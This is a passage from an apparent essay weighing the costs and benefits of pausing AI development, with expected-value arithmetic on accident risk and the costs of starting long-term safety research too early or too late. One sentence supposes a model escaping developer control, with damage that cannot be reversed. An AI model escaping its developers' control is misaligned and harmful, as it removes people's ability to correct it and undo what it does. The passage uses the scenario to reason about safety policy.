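Suppose a three-month pause costs $10 billion, about what OpenAI earned in the third quarter of 2026, and halves the chance of a serious accident. If that chance is 1 percent, the pause removes half a percentage point of risk, so it is worth the money only if the accident would do more than $2 trillion of damage. If the chance is 10 percent, the damage would only have to exceed $200 billion.

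The $10 billion figure overestimates the company's loss, because the company could keep selling its older models. But it leaves out what everyone else would lose, such as medical research that a better model might have sped up. McCarthy was right that these benefits count too. A false alarm would also reduce public trust, as Hanson feared.

A developer can release a delayed model three months later, but if the tests miss a real danger, it may be unable to recover a model that has escaped or reverse what the model has done. This difference justifies some pauses that later prove unnecessary, but not stopping at every warning, because a policy that never let developers release anything would lose all the benefits and probably its political support.

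Long-term research is much cheaper to get wrong. A hundred researchers at $500,000 a year each, including equipment, would cost $50 million a year. Starting ten years too early would waste up to $500 million, and the researchers could have spent those years on other dangers. If they started ten years too late, extra money might not make up the time, because some experiments can't begin until earlier ones have produced results.
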